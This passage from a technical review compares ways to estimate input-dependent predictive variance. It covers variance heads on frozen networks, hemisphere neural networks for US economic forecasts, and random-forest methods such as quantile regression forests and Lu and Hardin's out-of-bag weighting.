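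Averaging also made the intervals too wide. Over the 13 targets, the mixture's nominal 80% intervals contained 88.6% of outcomes, and its nominal 90% intervals contained 94.3%. A single head that used all the layers at once came closer, with 81.7% and 89.4%. At the 90% level, its intervals had the same average width as those from split conformal prediction, which had 89.9% coverage, but its median width was 16% smaller. The single head therefore gave most cases narrower intervals and a few much wider ones, as a variance that depends on the input should.

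Jordahn and colleagues then added variance heads to UMA and AllScAIP, two chemistry models pretrained on 100 million molecules. With 10,000 held-out molecules, replacing a constant variance with the average of linear heads improved the score from 0.29 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.35 to −1.94 for AllScAIP. The single head on all layers did well for AllScAIP (−1.59) but failed for UMA, where its score averaged 2.07 and varied widely between repeats. Retraining such models with a variance output would have taken too much compute, so the experiment shows that the heads are useful at this scale but includes no comparison with joint training.

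### Hemisphere Neural Networks

Some researchers have too few cases to hold any out. Quarterly US data from 1960 to 2022, for example, contain about 250 observations, and a forecaster wants to train on nearly all of them. In *From Reactive to Proactive Volatility Modeling with Hemisphere Neural Networks* (2023; published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2026), Goulet Coulombe, Frenette and Klieber train the mean and variance together but use out-of-bag residuals to set the size of the variance.

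The network has two shared layers followed by two branches, called hemispheres, with two layers each. One branch outputs the mean and the other outputs the variance. Because both outputs train the shared layers, these layers are more likely to retain information about the noise than those of a network that predicts only the mean. Standard volatility models in economics, such as GARCH, raise the predicted variance after large errors. The variance branch receives hundreds of economic indicators, so it can also raise the predicted variance in advance if some of them tend to change before turbulent periods.

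The procedure has five steps:

1. Train ordinary networks on subsamples, and let ν be the average squared out-of-bag residual.
2. Train 1,000 two-branch networks with the Gaussian loss, each on 80% of the data. Leave out blocks of eight consecutive quarters, and hold the average predicted variance at ν throughout training.
3. For each quarter t, compute the out-of-bag residual ε̂_t from the roughly 200 networks that did not train on it.
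4. Regress the log squared residuals on the log predicted variances v_t:

   log ε̂_t² = ζ₀ + ζ₁ log v_t + ξ_t.

5. Replace v_t with exp(ζ₀ + ζ₁ log v_t) times the average of exp(ξ_t).

Neighbouring quarters resemble each other, so a network could partly reconstruct a single missing quarter from the ones on either side. Leaving out two years at a time makes this harder.

Fixing the average in step 2 stops all the variances from shrinking together and determines how much of the variation counts as noise. But the loss still has no lower limit, because if the mean fits one quarter exactly, the variance for that quarter can go to zero while the others rise slightly to keep the average at ν. Early stopping, dropout (randomly removing units during training) and averaging over 1,000 networks all reduce this problem.

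The slope ζ₁ in step 4 lets the correction change the relative sizes of the variances as well as their overall scale. A slope of 1 multiplies every variance by the same constant, as in the correction that Jordahn and colleagues applied, and a slope of 0 replaces them all with one value. Without the last factor in step 5, the corrected variance would be too small, because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. With normal errors, it would be only about 28% of its proper size.

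### Forecasts of the US economy

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested the network's forecasts of five US series, one quarter and one year ahead. The table gives the average negative log predictive density for 2007 to 2022 (lower is better), leaving out 2020 for GDP and unemployment. The two-step network first fits the mean and then fits a GARCH model to its out-of-bag residuals. The other models include an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values; BART, a Bayesian sum of small trees; and DeepAR, Amazon's recurrent forecasting network.

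| Forecast | Hemisphere network | Two-step network | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, one quarter | −3.87 | −3.63 | −3.71 (BART) |
| GDP growth, one year | −3.61 | −3.36 | −3.55 (BART) |
| Unemployment, one quarter | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.11 (two-step, other volatility model) |
| Unemployment, one year | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.30 (Bayesian linear regression) |
| Stock returns, one quarter | −1.52 | −1.32 | −1.39 (autoregression) |
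| Inflation, one quarter | −3.41 | −3.47 | −3.52 (DeepAR) |
| Inflation, one year | −3.30 | −3.40 | −3.40 (autoregression) |
| Housing starts, one quarter | −1.07 | −0.93 | −1.15 (autoregression) |
| Housing starts, one year | −0.66 | −0.66 | −1.06 (autoregression) |

For stock returns one year ahead, the hemisphere network scored −1.27 and the autoregression −1.19. The network's clear weaknesses were inflation and housing starts, for which a simple autoregression with a changing variance was often better. Adding economic structure to the mean, with separate branches for expectations, the output gap and commodity prices, improved the one-quarter inflation score from −3.63 to −3.87 over 2007 to 2019. Nominal 68% intervals from this version contained 69.2% of outcomes in that period and 64.1% when the data ran to 2022.

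These results do not isolate the benefit of training the mean and variance together. The GARCH step in the two-step network uses only past errors, not the economic indicators, and the two networks predict different means. For GDP one year ahead, the two-step network's root-mean-square error was 1.46 times that of a benchmark autoregression, compared with 0.85 times for the hemisphere network. A fairer test would fit a variance model with the same inputs to the out-of-bag residuals.

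The hemisphere network was more dependable than the other machine-learning methods. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) reanalyzed the same forecasts to see how gains over an autoregression varied between targets, horizons and periods. The average gain in density forecasts was 17.1% for the hemisphere network, 5.9% for the two-step network with GARCH, −47.7% for BART and −99.7% for DeepAR. DeepAR learns its mean and variance jointly from the Gaussian loss without holding the average variance fixed. BART's failure had little to do with its means, since its point forecasts were nearly as accurate as the hemisphere network's and somewhat steadier. This comparison is not independent confirmation, because it reuses the original forecasts and has the same first author.

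### Three ways to use a forest

A random forest already has out-of-bag residuals, so the simplest approach is to fit a second forest that predicts their squares from the inputs. The second forest's prediction at a new input estimates σ²(x) plus the squared error of the first forest's estimate of the mean. Researchers have long corrected bias in a similar way, by fitting a second forest to the residuals themselves.

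The second forest needs much larger leaves than the first. With one bus trip per leaf, bootstrap samples and departure time as the only input, noise in the training outcomes adds 0.46σ² to the first forest's squared error in estimating the mean. If the second forest is built the same way, noise in the squared residuals gives its variance estimate a standard deviation of about √(2 × 0.46) = 0.96 times the true variance. Averaging 50 trips reduces this to 0.2. At the training inputs, the second forest has to use its own out-of-bag predictions, because its ordinary predictions partly reproduce the squared residuals it was fitted to.

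Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, needs only one forest. Its prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes, with weights w_i(x), and the same weights give an estimate of the whole distribution of outcomes:

F̂(y | x) = Σ_i w_i(x) 1{y_i ≤ y}.

The indicator 1{y_i ≤ y} is 1 if the outcome y_i is at most y and 0 otherwise. If training trips of 50 minutes or less have 90% of the weight at 8:00, the estimated 90% quantile is 50 minutes. A 95% prediction interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile, and its width can vary greatly with the input. Meinshausen reports that ozone levels are five times as predictable on some days as on others.

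The variance of this distribution tends to be too small when a few cases have most of the weight. If those cases share a conditional mean and a noise variance, and the splits do not depend on the outcomes, its expected value is

σ²(x)[1 − Σ_i w_i(x)²].

For the one-input bootstrapped forest this is only 0.54σ², although the out-of-bag estimate for the same forest was 1.46σ². Wide leaves can cause the opposite error, because differences in the conditional mean within a leaf add to the spread. Meinshausen's consistency proof rules out both problems by assuming that the number of cases in every leaf grows with the sample while their share of the data shrinks to zero. In the numerical examples, every leaf had more than ten cases. A forest grown to interpolation does not meet these conditions.

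Lu and Hardin (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation*, apply weights to the out-of-bag residuals instead of the outcomes. The weight v_i(x) counts how often training case i falls in the same leaf as x in trees grown without that case, divided by the total for all cases. The estimated mean squared prediction error is

Σ_i v_i(x)(y_i − f̂_oob(x_i))².

Adding weighted quantiles of the same residuals to the forest's prediction gives a prediction interval. Like the second forest, this method measures the noise plus the error in the estimated mean, but it also captures skew in the errors. It can work even when each leaf has only one of the cases used to grow the tree, because a leaf in a bootstrapped tree also contains about 0.6 left-out cases on average.

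Lu and Hardin illustrated their estimator with 1,000 cases and ten inputs, where the noise variance was 1 for negative values of the first input and 9 for positive values. Their estimate followed this change, whereas the usual average of squared out-of-bag residuals gave the same value everywhere. They report that their intervals were competitive with existing methods in simulations and better in some settings. They proved consistency for a stricter version of the estimator than the one used in practice.

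The first input in that example also determined the conditional mean, so splitting on it helped the forest predict the mean. If an input affects only the noise, splitting on it does little to improve those predictions, so the forest tends not to separate the input's high and low values. Both single-forest methods then average over cases with different variances. A second forest can find such an input because it chooses splits that help predict the squared residuals. A frozen network can have the same problem as the single-forest methods, since it may lack the features that its variance head needs.

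### Penalise the mean or let it overfit

Methods for networks differ in how closely they let the mean fit the training data. Wong-Toi and colleagues penalise the mean and variance together, so that the mean leaves some noise in the training residuals. Jordahn and colleagues allow the mean to fit arbitrarily closely and learn the variance from other data. They did not compare their method directly with Wong-Toi and colleagues' penalty search. Their mean networks also used a weight penalty and early stopping, so the difference between the two approaches is partly one of degree.

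Wang and colleagues' result gives some support to letting the mean overfit. A strong penalty biases the fitted mean, and the missed signal then counts as noise in the variance estimate, as the rush-hour delay did when 8:00 and 22:00 shared a single mean. Overfitting mostly adds variance to the fitted mean. A researcher can estimate that variance by comparing networks trained on separate halves of the data, then subtract it, although the variance heads do not do this. The theorem covers only one input variable with evenly spaced values, so it is at most a guide for deep networks.

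Although penalties allow both functions to learn from every training case, choosing the penalties safely takes held-out data, because an interpolating network can make every training error look small. Jordahn and colleagues make a similar point about the joint methods they tested, all of which needed held-out cases to correct their variances. Out-of-bag residuals avoid setting cases aside, but the hemisphere method trains 1,000 networks to get them, which is practical for 250 quarters of data but not for a large pretrained model.

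The methods also differ in how much tuning they need. A search over penalties trains the whole network many times, even if the search is restricted to a single line of settings. Linear heads can be fitted without retraining the network, which took about one hour on a CPU once the layer outputs had been saved. Each training run of a network for a single target took about 16 hours on a GPU.

Freezing the mean protects its accuracy but also prevents it from improving. β-NLL had slightly lower absolute errors than the mean-only network on most of the 13 targets, perhaps because it gave noisy cases less weight, although it also had the advantage of a search over β on held-out data. When overfitting is clearly harmful, as with few inputs or very noisy outcomes, regularizing the mean somewhat is worthwhile in itself. A researcher can still estimate the variance from held-out data afterwards.

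Neither approach guarantees good variances when new data differ from the old. Jordahn and colleagues measured the probability that a random molecule from another collection, Alchemy, gets a higher predicted variance than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average of linear heads was best on only three of ten targets. For internal energy at 0 K, it had a large likelihood advantage on familiar molecules, but its probability was 0.71, compared with 0.85 for a single head on all the layers and 0.91 for a network trained jointly with the Gaussian loss.

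The hemisphere network had a similar problem after the pandemic. For unemployment one year ahead, its predicted volatility explained 49% of the variation in the size of forecast errors from 2007 to 2019. When the period also included 2021 and 2022, the figure fell to −123%, which means the network did much worse than predicting the same error size every time. Such a change cannot be detected in advance from out-of-bag or held-out residuals in the old data. Variance heads take little compute to refit once outcomes from the new setting arrive. The result with 200 held-out cases suggests that a small sample might be enough.
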